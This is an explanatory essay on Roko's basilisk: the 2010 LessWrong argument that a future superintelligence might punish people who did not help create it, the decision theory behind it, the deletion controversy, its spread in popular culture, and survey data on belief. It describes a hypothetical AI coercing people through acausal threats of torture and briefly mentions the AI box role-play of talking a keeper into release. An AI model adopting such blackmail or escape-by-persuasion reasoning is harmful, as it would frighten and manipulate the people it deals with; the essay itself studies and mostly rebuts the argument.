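# Who believes in Roko's basilisk and other acausal threats from future AI, and why

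## What does the argument say, and why do most people who study it reject it?

Roko's basilisk is an argument about artificial intelligence that a user called Roko posted on the web forum LessWrong on 23 July 2010. According to the argument, a future superintelligence (an AI much more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task) might punish people who knew that it could exist and did not help to create it. The argument is named after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because merely hearing the argument would supposedly expose a person to the punishment. Such a threat is called acausal because it comes from an agent that cannot affect its target now. It is meant to work because the agent and the target can each predict what the other would do.

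LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk*, the forum's own account, reports that users broadly rejected the argument when it appeared and that scepticism has grown since. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, an article on a wiki hostile to the forum, agrees on this point and describes the comments under the original post as full of refutations. A few people have nevertheless judged the argument correct. Others have worried about it, some while judging it wrong. Both reactions depend on ideas that were familiar on LessWrong in 2010 but are unfamiliar almost everywhere else.

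### LessWrong and coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, founded LessWrong in 2009 to discuss reasoning, decision-making and AI. One of his main concerns was how to give a superintelligence safe goals. People describe their own wishes badly, and a very capable AI might carry out a faulty description to the letter. Yudkowsky (2004) therefore proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that the AI should work out what humanity would want on reflection and act on that. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI would predict what idealised versions of people would want "if we knew more, thought faster", repeat the prediction for humanity as a whole, and look for the desires on which the results converge.

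Yudkowsky called an AI that reliably preserved human values "Friendly". The Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, aimed to bring about such an AI and asked the public for donations. By 2010 Yudkowsky had described the 2004 proposal as obsolete, but according to RationalWiki people around the institute still discussed it as a current plan. Roko's post was about this plan and the people who paid for it.

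### Newcomb's problem and timeless decision theory

The argument also relies on a dispute in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. The dispute centres on Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives this version. A player faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in the opaque box if she expected the player to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected the player to take both. She has already gone. The player can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing).

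A player who considers only what the choice can cause will take both boxes, because the contents are already fixed and the two boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. But players who reason this way tend to find the opaque box empty. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, a one-boxer receives on average 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, while a two-boxer receives 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000. With these payoffs, one-boxers do better on average whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

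Causal decision theory, which *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes as the modern academic standard, recommends taking both boxes. Its defenders reply to the figures above that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people, and that this is no reason to become irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor responds only to which boxes players will take, not to how they reason, and that anyone can choose to take just one box.

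*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) proposed a theory that recommends one-boxing. Under this theory, an agent should choose as if it were settling the output of its reasoning wherever anyone runs or predicts that reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, yet it makes no sense to imagine one showing a different answer while the other still shows 7336. The same is true of a player and a good predictor's model of that player, so a player who imagines taking both boxes should also imagine that the predictor foresaw it and left the opaque box empty.

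The theory does not treat every correlation in this way. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss an imaginary lesion that causes both a love of smoking and cancer, so smokers die more often even though smoking itself is harmless. Quitting would protect nobody, because the lesion does not model anyone's reasoning or respond to their decisions. The special link arises only when one party accurately models another's reasoning. The main objections to the basilisk involve this condition.

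In 2010 the theory was still incomplete, and Yudkowsky's paper left the formal statement of the decision procedure for later. According to LessWrong's *Timeless Decision Theory*, functional decision theory, the subject of the 2017 paper, has since replaced timeless decision theory.

### Cooperation and threats without contact

Similar reasoning applies to agents who never meet. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the version that Soares and Fallenstein use, each scores 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 3 and the cooperator 0. Suppose the two players are exact copies. A causal reasoner takes the copy's choice as given, with some probability *p* that it cooperates, and expects 2*p* from cooperating and 2*p* + 1 from defecting. Defecting is always one point better, so both copies defect and each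 scores 1. An agent following timeless decision theory recognizes that the two choices must match, so it cooperates to score 2 instead of 1. It would also cooperate if the other player made the same choice only 90% of the time, because cooperating would then score 1.8 on average and defecting 1.2.

Many decision theorists still hold that defecting against one's own copy is rational. Those who favour cooperation can extend it to distant places and times, because the calculation doesn't depend on either. Caspar Oesterheld argues that people could cooperate this way with civilisations elsewhere in the universe, an application of what the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality. According to LessWrong, the timeless version requires both players to follow the theory and to know this about each other.

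If promises can work without contact, perhaps threats can too. LessWrong gives the example of Alice, who lives now, and Bob, a program that does not exist yet. Bob will do things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she did not. Alice has Bob's source code and is certain that he will one day run. She can see what he will do, so she has a reason to leave the money even though Bob has never communicated with her.

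The threat fails if Bob reasons causally. By the time he runs, Alice has already decided, so punishing her would waste resources, and she can see from his code that he won't do it. The threat therefore requires Bob to treat his decision and Alice's prediction of it as linked. Alice can reason causally herself, because she acts first and Bob responds afterwards. If she were sure of his response, ordinary prudence would persuade her to comply.

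### The post of July 2010

Roko put Alice's position to the donors of the Singularity Institute and gave Bob's to the AI that they were paying for. The post, "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", was dense and did not number its steps. Its reasoning comes to this:

1. Humanity may one day build a superintelligence that carries out its coherent extrapolated volition.
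2. That AI would prefer that people in its past had done more to create it, because people die every day that it does not exist.
3. It would judge as a strict utilitarian, adding up benefits and harms across everyone, and would accept an injustice to some donors for the sake of a much larger number of people.
4. It would not confine itself to causal reasoning, and so would carry out a punishment even though the conduct it wanted to change lay in the past.
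5. People who think about this AI today can predict its policy well enough for the policy to influence them.
6. Some of those people would give more in order to escape.

The conclusion is that the AI may have committed itself to punishing everyone who knew about existential risks (dangers that could end humanity or ruin its future) but didn't give all their disposable income to reducing them.

Roko conceded that this would be unjust but called it "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian". The AI would be most likely to target people who had thought about the argument, since they had the best chance of simulating its reasoning, while people who had never considered it would be safe. According to RationalWiki, the post also suggested that the AI might punish simulations of donors. If a donor died before the AI existed, it could only punish a simulation, and the argument would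 then depend on the further premise that people should care about what happens to a simulated copy as they care about themselves.

The "trick" of the title was a way out for donors who could not give everything. Roko assumed the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality. Someone who bought a lottery ticket and firmly resolved to give any winnings to AI research would therefore win in some branch and keep their side of the bargain. A commenter asked whether Roko was really doing this, and Roko replied "sure".

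Rob Bensinger explains in a 2015 account on LessWrong that Roko offered the scenario as an argument against building an AI that acted on humanity's considered wishes. Roko reasoned that if such an AI would torture the people who had helped it most, its designers had chosen the wrong goal. A commenter remarked that threats of torture would sooner bring the institute a mob with pitchforks than money. Roko agreed and sided with the mob, asking for a design that could not use negative incentives against people who worked on existential risk.

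As a criticism of coherent extrapolated volition, the argument is weakest at premise 3, the claim that the AI would be a ruthless utilitarian. Yudkowsky objected that torture and blackmail are contrary to common human values, so an AI that acted on what humanity would want on reflection would use neither. If some design did behave that way, its builders could choose another. The objection is strong against the AI that Roko described, but it does not cover others. A later LessWrong post, which argues that acausal threats may work on humans after all, replaces the benevolent AI with any superintelligence whose goals depend on its own existence. This change creates another weakness, because once the threat can come from any AI, a rival AI could make the opposite threat. Yudkowsky, who deleted Roko's post within hours, later explained that he had never thought the original scenario might be right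 but was afraid that some unknown variant might be. The remaining objections apply to the variants too.

### Would the AI carry out the punishment?

Commenters in 2010 objected to premise 4. Once the AI exists, people have already either donated or not. Torturing those who didn't would use up resources and could not make the AI exist any sooner. An agent with any other use for those resources would not carry out the torture, and people who understood this in advance would have no reason to fear it.

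In a 2014 comment, Yudkowsky called the AI's lack of incentive to carry out the punishment the most blatant obstacle to the basilisk. He also gave the best reply to this objection, which is that it relies on causal decision theory. The same reasoning leads players to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and to defect against their own copies in the prisoner's dilemma. Anyone who thinks those answers are wrong, as Yudkowsky does, cannot rule out the punishment merely by pointing out that effects do not precede their causes.

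The reply shows that the objection is not a proof, because some serious theories allow an agent to keep a commitment that no longer benefits it, but it does not show that those theories recommend carrying out threats. According to LessWrong, an agent's ability to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma does not imply that others can blackmail it, and cooperation, unlike blackmail, benefits both sides.

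The later LessWrong post suggests that the AI could maintain the threat with few resources by punishing people in only a small, randomly chosen fraction of the possible worlds in which it exists. But the AI would still have to gain something from actual punishment that it would not gain from people's mere belief in it. Yudkowsky argues that a blackmailing AI would much prefer people to believe in the threat while it used no resources to carry it out. In prisoner's dilemma terms, the AI would defect by torturing nobody. Whether this would work depends on how well its targets can tell that it is bluffing.

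### Can a human predict a superintelligence?

Premise 5 requires people alive today to act as Newcomb's predictor. Alice could be sure what Bob would do because she had read his code. Someone who imagines a cruel AI can't read its code, and their prediction stays the same whatever a real AI would do, so a real AI would have no reason to match its conduct to that prediction. Yudkowsky thought that even two AIs that knew a lot about each other and were eager to cooperate would find it hard to reach the necessary confidence. He also wrote that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to become a victim even by deliberately trying.

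The same consideration explains why Yudkowsky, in his angry comment under the original post, told Roko not to think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail him. He thought only detailed thinking could give such an AI a motive. He also doubted that anyone foolish enough to try would manage the necessary detail.

The later post answers that a person does not need to model the whole of a superintelligence, because most of its mind has no bearing on the decision to punish. The reasoning that leads to punishment is short enough for a human to follow. If the AI would go through the same reasoning, the post argues, the person and the AI are like two calculators of different designs working on the same sum.

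A short, accurate model of the AI's relevant reasoning would be detailed enough, but a person would also need to know that this reasoning settles what the AI does, and that nothing else in a mind far larger than their own overrides it. The post considers an AI that runs through the argument in a sealed-off part of its mind and then ignores the result. The post's response is that if the AI can discard the argument, the human was wrong to think the argument sound, which is also the sceptic's position. Alice knew what Bob would do because the example gave her his code, but nobody has the code of an AI that does not exist.

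### Refusing to give in

Even if prediction in both directions were possible, the argument would still need premise 6, because a threat is worth making only if somebody gives in to it. In 2010, Yudkowsky advised people to accept every acausal trade that benefits both sides and to ignore every attempt at acausal blackmail.

Yudkowsky and Soares give an example of why this might succeed. A blackmailer has information that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if it came out. She can start a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she cannot stop the program herself once it is running. She therefore starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. A causal reasoner who received the demand would pay the $1,000 to avoid losing $1,000,000, so the blackmailer, foreseeing this, starts the program. An agent following functional decision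 theory would refuse even after receiving the demand, and because the blackmailer foresees that too, she never sends it.

The result depends on how often the blackmailer makes mistakes. If in 0.09% of cases she wrongly expects payment from someone who would refuse, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average (0.0009 × $1,000,000), which is less than the $1,000 she demands. Above 0.1%, paying is cheaper. In general, refusing is the better policy when the chance of suffering the harm anyway, multiplied by the size of the harm, is less than the amount demanded.

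This rule is less reassuring in Roko's case than the slogan "ignore blackmail" suggests, because the harm is extreme. If the torture were a billion times worse than giving up one's income, refusing would be the better policy only if a refuser's chance of being tortured anyway were below one in a billion. That chance may well be low enough, since it is the product of several small chances, starting with the chance that such an AI ever exists. But a frightened person can always imagine a worse torture. The later LessWrong post ends with the claim that nothing matters more than avoiding sufficiently painful torture, whatever the odds. One commenter replied that expected value has two factors, so an outcome must be likely enough as well as bad enough to outweigh everything else.

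The post argues more convincingly that refusing protects someone only if the AI distinguishes between those who refuse and those who give in. Many readers have found the basilisk deeply disturbing, and some of them might act on it. An AI could therefore adopt a policy of punishing everyone who knew about the basilisk, including people who had privately resolved to refuse. RationalWiki answers that an AI unable to tell that a person would refuse does not have a good enough model of that person to make an acausal deal with them. This answer is sound for threats aimed at individuals but weaker against a blanket policy. The AI would then have to weigh the people it frightened into helping against the people it turned into enemies. Roko, for example, responded to the imagined threat by calling for a different AI.

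A threatener might also try to commit before its target has resolved to refuse. Yudkowsky has discussed this move using the ultimatum game, in which two players get nothing unless they agree on how to divide a sum. If the other player demands $6 where he considers $5 fair, he agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player then gets slightly less than $5 on average, so committing early to the demand gains them nothing. Yudkowsky expects the principle to hold generally, but he has not proved it. According to LessWrong, nobody has formally defined an equilibrium free of blackmail. Nobody has shown that timeless decision theory or its relatives would ever give in, either.

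### Disagreement about the reasons

The later post observes that LessWrong users agree that acausal threats do not work on humans but disagree about why, and concludes that the question is still open. That inference is weak, because the basilisk argument needs all six of its premises. A reader who rejects any one of them has enough reason to reject the conclusion, and readers can reject different premises without contradicting one another. RationalWiki adds that each further condition makes the whole less probable, even when it makes the story more gripping. If six independent premises each had a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be about 1.6%. In a later comment regretting ever having come across these ideas, Roko put the probability involved at something like 1 in 500.

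A commenter on the later post proposed a test for anyone who finds that figure too high to dismiss. That person could write a program that reasons in explicit steps to the belief that a distant agent is blackmailing it, and then check whether each step is valid.

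## How did a deleted forum post become famous?

Roko's post was visible on LessWrong for only a few hours. The argument has since appeared in a national magazine, a webcomic, a music video and a television drama, and a former White House adviser has spoken of discussing it there. The usual explanation is that Yudkowsky made the argument famous by trying to suppress it. This explains the attention it received in the first few years well, but the later attention less well.

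### The deletion and the ban

In the post of 23 July 2010, Roko wrote that one person at the Singularity Institute, who wished to stay anonymous, had already been "severely worried by this, to the point of having terrible nightmares". The report is second-hand and concerns only one person, but it is the earliest evidence of distress over the argument, and later writers have often repeated it.

Yudkowsky began his reply, which LessWrong reproduces, by quoting Roko's sentence about the nightmares, and then called him an idiot. He said he was removing the post because it might give people "horrible nightmares" and might give distant superintelligences a motive for blackmail. He complained that a person had to be really clever to come up with "a genuinely dangerous thought", and that Roko had not been clever enough to keep quiet about it. He also added a note explaining his use of capital letters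 to bystanders who might think he was as crazy as Roko.

Yudkowsky did not say plainly in that comment that Roko's scenario was wrong. Later accounts quoted "a genuinely dangerous thought" as his verdict on the basilisk. He says this is a misreading, but it is an easy one to make.

He then deleted the post with all its comments and banned the subject. He did not ban Roko, who deleted their own account soon afterwards. According to RationalWiki, occasional allusions to the basilisk and some discussion of press coverage survived on the forum despite the ban. By October 2015, when LessWrong published its own page about the argument, the ban was no longer in effect. Roko eventually came back and has posted short comments on a page called *Roko's Shortform*, which dates from October 2020.

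Yudkowsky gave his fullest explanation on Reddit in August 2014, writing that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko. He said he was shocked that someone who believed they had found an idea that would get its readers tortured had promptly posted it on the public internet. He had immediately dismissed Roko's version and moved on to the variants that worried him, forgetting that his readers were not professionals in the field and would not do the same. He thought nobody could gain anything by learning of such scenarios, so he saw no reason to leave the post up, however unlikely any of them was to work.

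Yudkowsky compared the affair to "BLIT", a 1988 story by David Langford that gave "basilisk" its modern sense of information that harms whoever perceives it. In the story, vandals paint a mind-destroying image on walls. Yudkowsky observed that the vandals are the villains and the good characters try to clean the walls.

He was recalling events from four years earlier and defending himself. His 2010 comment supports part of this account, because it already objected to spreading a possibly dangerous idea for no good reason. But it did not say that Roko's own version was obviously wrong, and that omission caused much of the damage.

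### How members judged the ban

Most members who argued about the deletion in 2010 had not read the post, and those who had would not describe it. One commenter urged people to stop reading even the thread about the deletion, because it would make them curious. Another argued that a post was almost certainly not worth keeping if it raised the chance of a disastrous AI by a trillionth of a percent. Critics replied that nobody could estimate such a number, or even be sure whether the post raised or lowered the risk. They also said that deleting posts made the community look paranoid, which would make it worse at preventing disasters.

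The angriest critic argued that if a tiny probability of catastrophe could justify censorship, it could justify anything. The same member claimed to have a copy of everything on LessWrong, including deleted comments, and asked whether assassins would be coming. A calmer commenter pointed out that nobody who had read the post was reposting it, and took this as a sign that readers agreed with Yudkowsky. They could have done something similar to what Digg users did in 2007, when they flooded that news site with a leaked decryption key after moderators tried to remove the key.

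Members later discussed whether to add a question about the ban to the community survey. The member who suggested it had found nobody who still defended Yudkowsky's handling of the matter, and wanted to know whether anyone approved of it. An opponent objected that respondents would be tempted to disapprove just to show that they were not in a cult. The reply was that nobody would have called a result of 100% approval meaningless, so 90% disapproval would have to count as evidence too.

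A harder objection to answer was that "I disagree" would group people who wanted a separate thread with warnings with people who wanted no moderation at all. Most members might dislike what Yudkowsky did without agreeing on a better alternative, in which case he would have faced criticism whatever he chose. The member who raised this objection also wanted an answer option for people who were sick of the subject.

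By November 2014 the mood was largely against Yudkowsky. In the LessWrong thread *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, one member guessed that his reaction had caused "probably a hundred more people" to hear of the basilisk, which now looks like a large underestimate, and added that anyone could have foreseen this. Another thought he shouldn't complain about RationalWiki's version when he had kept the original off his own site. Several wanted a short, amused apology instead of his long rebuttals. Someone proposed selling plush basilisks to raise money for the institute. One member, who had idolised Yudkowsky to an unhealthy degree, was grateful that the affair had shown he was human.

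Yudkowsky joined the thread, still discouraging the topic three months after publicly regretting his outburst. He wrote that the thread remained up because he was "feeling too lethargic to delete it", and that official policy was to discuss the subject elsewhere. A member complained that he had recently expelled people from the LessWrong Facebook group without warning, including several who had commented on an article about the basilisk. Yudkowsky replied that he had been removing everyone who made stupid comments, and that only some of them had mocked the basilisk.

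### RationalWiki and Slate

The first known retelling came a few months after the deletion, when an anonymous editor added a passage to RationalWiki's article about LessWrong. The editor described an idea "so horrible" that the forum had to censor it "for our sanity", and assured readers that the members "really do believe that". The passage didn't mention punishment, donors or decision theory. The story at this point was about censorship, and it presented an argument that most commenters had rejected as the belief of the whole forum.

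RationalWiki later published an article on the basilisk. Its founder explained in a 2014 LessWrong comment that readers of the forum had been sending emails about the basilisk. They were obsessing over it even though they knew intellectually that it was silly, and they could not discuss it on LessWrong. Answering them individually took too much work, so the founder wrote the article instead, and reported receiving no such emails since.

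The only evidence for this is the founder's own comment, which does not give the number of emails. The founder was also a critic of LessWrong and had some interest in showing that the ban had done harm. But the account is plausible, and it describes a more direct consequence of the ban than curiosity. In this account, people who wanted reassurance went to another site because they could not get it on LessWrong.

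For several years RationalWiki was the main source on the incident, because the people who could have corrected it were not allowed to discuss the subject on the forum where it had started. Its editors had trouble following Roko's reasoning and thought he was arguing for supporting Yudkowsky's AI programme, when he was arguing against it. From there the claim spread that people used the basilisk to solicit donations. Defenders of the forum pointed out in 2015 that nobody making this claim had produced an example.

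RationalWiki also suggested that readers would understand more if they replaced "artificial intelligence" with "God" and "acausal trade" with "prayer". The substitution makes the story easy to follow, but the argument depends on whether a person and an AI can predict each other, and the substitution drops that question.

In June 2014 the basilisk reached the link-sharing site MetaFilter, in a post called *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014). According to the post, some LessWrong members took the idea seriously enough to try to work out how to erase the evidence of their lives, so that no AI could reconstruct and torture them. The post then jokingly warned first-time readers that it might have just put a simulation of them in danger. Roko had addressed a small circle of potential donors who already thought about superintelligence, but this warning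 was aimed at anyone who clicked.

A month later, on 17 July, the columnist David Auerbach wrote about the basilisk for a general audience in Slate, under the headline "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". He described it as dangerous only to people who had committed to timeless decision theory, and wrote that "at least some" LessWrong members accepted all of the basilisk's premises. He quoted a friend's suggestion that belief in it might be a "referendum on autism".

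LessWrong objects that Auerbach and the writers who followed him cited no evidence of what members believed other than the forum's moderation. The objection is fair, but LessWrong also admits that the ban had made better evidence hard to collect.

### From a webcomic to the White House

In November 2014 the basilisk appeared in xkcd, a webcomic popular with programmers and scientists. The strip is mainly about Yudkowsky's "AI box" experiment, a role-play in which one person plays an AI and tries to talk another into releasing it. The basilisk comes up only in the caption that appears when a reader hovers over the drawing, where the cartoonist, Randall Munroe, imagines an AI that will torment everyone who failed to make fun of the people who worry about the basilisk.

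Some LessWrong members were annoyed that many readers would now learn about the serious question of how to contain an AI alongside an idea that readers were expected to mock. Readers who looked up the name would mostly find RationalWiki. One member reported that a search for "lesswrong roko basilisk" listed RationalWiki's article first and showed nothing by Yudkowsky on the first page.

In 2015 the Canadian musician Grimes included a character named Rococo Basilisk in the video for her song "Flesh Without Blood". She described the character as "doomed to be eternally tortured by an artificial intelligence" and also a little like Marie Antoinette, so in her version the basilisk is the victim. In 2018 Elon Musk, whom Roko had mentioned in the original post, thought of the same pun and contacted her. Grimes said he was the first person in three years to understand the joke. They began a relationship,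 and the argument became celebrity news that the press had to explain.

Later that year Grimes released "We Appreciate Power". Its press release said that future AI overlords would see that listeners had supported their message and would be less likely to delete the listeners' children. This reversed the premise of Roko's post, which was that learning about the AI supposedly put readers at risk.

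Also in 2018, a theatre festival in Washington staged a play called *Roko's Basilisk*, and the anthropologist Beth Singler published *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, which treats the idea as a form of implicit religion. "Plaything", a 2025 episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, refers to the basilisk.

Explanations for newcomers kept changing the details. In *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), a post on the network Freethought Blogs, the AI threatens to clone people and torture the clones. The post describes the idea as basically a meme for mocking LessWrong, or technology enthusiasts in general, and says it is unclear how seriously the forum ever took it. The popular-science site IFLScience attributes the sentence about the nightmares to Yudkowsky, who was quoting Roko. This error makes a report by the argument's inventor look like testimony from the forum's founder.

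Even LessWrong members can get the story wrong. When a newcomer asked *Where can I read about the Roko's Basilisk drama?*, a member answered that Roko had written a comment about an AI that would torture everyone who did not contribute to its creation. Roko had actually written a post, and the AI he described would punish only those who knew about it and did not contribute.

By 2026 the basilisk had become a way of talking about the AI industry. In Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026), Albert Burneko compares it with the attitude of AI developers who warn of human extinction but keep building AI. Burneko argues that the developers and the thought experiment rely on the same trick of presenting a dangerous AI as inevitable, so that helping to build it seems the only choice left. Roko had wanted people to choose a different AI, which is closer to Burneko's position than to the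 one Burneko attacks.

In July 2026, two months before Burneko's article, Sriram Krishnan, a former senior White House policy adviser on AI, spoke about having discussed Roko's basilisk at the White House. Dawn's *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026) reported that he had announced in early June that he would leave at the end of the month, and the Revolving Door Project, which tracks the careers of American officials, also dates his exit to June. His remark is evidence that people in the White House knew of the argument, but not that anyone there believed it, since people often discuss ideas they don't accept.

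### Did the ban make it famous?

Most people who tell this story attribute the post's fame to the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it. The effect is named after the singer Barbra Streisand, whose 2003 lawsuit over a photograph of her house made the photograph famous.

Good evidence supports this explanation for the early years. RationalWiki notes that LessWrong users often posted silly extrapolations of the forum's ideas, almost all of which got some downvotes and no further attention. Roko's post got a furious reply from LessWrong's founder. The first outside account was mostly about the censorship, so without the ban its author would have had little to write about. If the person who started the RationalWiki article is right about the emails, the longer article also exists because of the ban.

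But people remember the cases in which censorship failed. A LessWrong user argued in 2015 that censorship might work 99% of the time and still have a reputation for failure, because nobody notices when it succeeds. The user claimed that moderators of a technology forum on Reddit had automatically removed every post about Tesla for more than a year before anybody realised.

In 2010, one commenter put the number of deleted articles on LessWrong in the hundreds, and those did not become famous. In the argument over the survey question, a member recalled that Yudkowsky had recently intervened over a user's posts on radical feminism. The member thought this might have attracted similar attention, but it did not.

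Research on governments shows that censorship can backfire, though not always by making people curious. In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018), William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts studied China's blocking of Instagram on 29 September 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong. People in mainland China need a tool such as a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through a computer abroad, to use a blocked site, so anyone who posts on one with a mainland location attached must be getting round the block. Hobbs and Roberts collected 419,279 Instagram posts with mainland locations from September and October 2014, and more than 2.3 million from Twitter, which China had blocked since 2009. People who attach their location are not typical users, so the researchers also examined app downloads, Wikipedia page views and the growth of Chinese-language Twitter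 accounts.

One VPN app rose from 1,229th to 6th among iPhone downloads in China in a day. ChinaFile's *They Can Take Our Freedom, But They Will Never Take Our Instagram* reported at the time that four of the country's 50 most popular free apps on 30 September were VPNs. By 1 November, Chinese-language Twitter accounts had 33,750 more followers than the earlier trend predicted. In an Open Technology Fund interview about the study, the researchers also described a jump in views of Chinese Wikipedia pages on Tiananmen Square and Communist Party leaders.

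Hobbs and Roberts found that about 80% of the first accounts the new Twitter users followed were for entertainment or sport, yet within two days these users were discussing Hong Kong as often as established users. They had been trying to get back on Instagram rather than looking for politics, but the tool that restored Instagram also opened other blocked sites. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect and distinguish it from the Streisand effect. Fewer people used Instagram after the block, but access to other material that the government had banned long before grew.

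The study therefore gives only limited support to the usual story about the basilisk, because people weren't regularly reading Roko's post and didn't need a way to continue. The worried readers who wrote to the founder of the RationalWiki article are a closer parallel. They too wanted something they could no longer get in the usual place, and their search led them to a site full of other criticism of LessWrong.

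Hobbs and Roberts illustrate the Streisand effect itself with cases such as a French Wikipedia-like site whose most-viewed page was one that an intelligence agency had reportedly asked it to alter. Famous cases like this cannot show how often the effect occurs. They also cite earlier work by Roberts, which found that even small obstacles greatly reduce what people read, especially when they do not notice the censorship. LessWrong's readers did notice Yudkowsky's censorship, and the post might well have disappeared if he had removed it without comment.

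Demand for forbidden material can also rise without any new ban. Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China*, studied the lockdown of Wuhan in January 2020. The number of people posting on Twitter with a location in China immediately rose 1.4-fold and stayed 10% above its earlier level. About 320,000 people joined Twitter because of the crisis. A surge of interest in something forbidden therefore doesn't by itself show that the ban caused it.

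The main rival explanation is that the basilisk is a good story, which people could enjoy passing on without believing the argument. A reader can repeat it in two sentences without knowing any decision theory, and it ends with a threat to the listener. LessWrong compares its spread with that of creepypasta, the horror stories that people share online, and observes that people enjoy sending each other links to supposedly harmful material.

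The dates support this explanation for the later period. Almost four years passed between the ban and the Slate article, and much of the wider fame came after the ban had ended. In 2018 anyone could read about the basilisk on LessWrong, so a wish to see something forbidden cannot explain why Musk and Grimes made the same pun. But they might never have heard of it if the ban had not kept the story alive until 2014. There is no similar post that Yudkowsky left alone to compare it with, so nobody can say how far a good story would have spread without a ban.

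The two explanations also overlap, because the ban became one of the most appealing parts of the story. IFLScience wrote about the basilisk after LessWrong had lifted its ban, but still described it in the headline as a "banned thought experiment" that readers might regret reading about.

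## How many people accept it, and how many worry?

For six years, claims that LessWrong members believed in the basilisk were based on little more than the ban on discussing it. Then, in a 2016 survey, 75 of the 1,469 people who gave an opinion (5.1%) said the argument was correct. More than four times as many said they had at some point felt anxious about it. No other survey is known to have covered either question in such detail, but the 5.1% figure is less reliable than it looks.

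### Who took the survey

LessWrong users had surveyed themselves since 2009. By 2016 many readers had left the forum for related blogs and social media, and the organisers wanted to reach this "diaspora" too. The recruitment post, *LessWrong 2016 survey*, gave a link that anyone could use until 1 May and asked readers to share it with friends who were less connected to the community. The survey did not collect names. One commenter had the whole family, "all semi-converts", fill it in on one computer and asked whether all their answers would count.

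The survey had 3,083 participants, about twice as many as the previous one. Their average age was 28, and 84% were male. More than half (54%) had never registered a LessWrong account, 85% had not commented there in the past year, and only 13% read it regularly. By comparison, 64% regularly read Slate Star Codex, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. The results therefore describe the wider rationalist community, the loose movement that had grown up around these sites, better than they describe the people who argued about Roko's post in 2010.

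The organisers gave the basilisk a whole section of the questionnaire because they feared that one or two questions would only encourage speculation. About a third of the participants skipped the section or gave up before reaching it. Of the 2,077 who answered its first question, 1,521 knew what the thought experiment was, 158 had only heard of it, and 398 had never heard of it.

The next question was where people had read the argument. Roko's post on LessWrong got 323 answers, RationalWiki 314, LessWrong's wiki 234, word of mouth 222, Reddit 171, news articles 71 and xkcd 61, while 194 people named another source. The figure for Roko's post is surprisingly high, since the post was visible for only a few hours and just 171 participants in the whole survey had been around since the forum began. Many of the 323 had probably read a copy or confused the post with a later page. RationalWiki's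 share fits its reputation as the main outside source. The Slate article and xkcd brought the basilisk to a much larger public, but few people in this community learned of it from either.

### How many said that the argument was correct

The survey asked, "Do you think Roko's argument for the Basilisk is correct?" Of those who answered, 1,055 (71.8%) said no, 75 said yes, and the remaining 339 (23.1%) chose "Yes but I don't think it's logical conclusions apply for other reasons".

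If the middle answer is counted as a rejection, 95% of those with an opinion did not accept Roko's basilisk. That answer suits someone who thinks the conclusion would follow from the premises but that at least one premise is false, and such a person rejects the argument. The people who chose it were also about as likely as those who said no to give money to Yudkowsky's institute. Adding both kinds of yes together would therefore give a misleading figure of 28% acceptance in the community.

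Another question was whether "Basilisk-like thought experiments" were dangerous. Of the 1,509 people who answered, 809 (just over half) said no. The most common worry, held by 253 people, was that such arguments made everybody involved look foolish. Another 194 saw some other social danger, such as a cult making use of the idea, and 63 saw a danger arising from decision theory. A further 136 saw both of these dangers, and 54 gave other reasons.

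In total, 199 people thought such arguments might be dangerous for reasons of decision theory, far more than the 75 who called Roko's argument correct. Someone can reject Roko's argument and still fear unknown variants of it, as Yudkowsky did.

The answers of the 75 are harder to explain. Anyone who believes that hearing an argument exposes people to torture should think the argument is dangerous, yet only 36 of the 75 chose an answer that mentioned decision theory. The other 39 may have understood "correct" in some weaker sense, thought of the AI as offering rewards as well as punishments, or not meant their answer.

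### How many of the 75 meant it

Surveys are bad at measuring rare beliefs because a few people in any survey misread the question, click at random or choose the funniest answer. Scott Alexander calls the share of such answers the "lizardman constant", after a poll in which about 4% of respondents agreed that lizard people rule the earth. These answers can account for most of the apparent support for a rare belief, though they hardly affect the figure for a common one.

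Suppose that only 1% of the 1,469 people, or 15, really accepted the basilisk, and that 4% of the others said yes by mistake or as a joke. That would add 58 false yes answers, for a total of 73. The total would also be 73 if 5% accepted it and everyone answered accurately. The actual count of 75 fits both cases equally well. Believers who wrongly said no wouldn't offset the false yes answers, because 4% of 15 is less than one person.

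The survey's analyst had expected no more than a couple of percent to say yes, and regretted not asking whether Barack Obama was a hippopotamus to estimate how many people were giving joke answers. The survey did include other checks for false answers. It listed an invented story, *Synthesis*, among the real ones, and only seven of the roughly 1,700 people who answered claimed to have read all of it. Only one of those seven called the basilisk correct. Two people also claimed to be regular readers of an invented blog.

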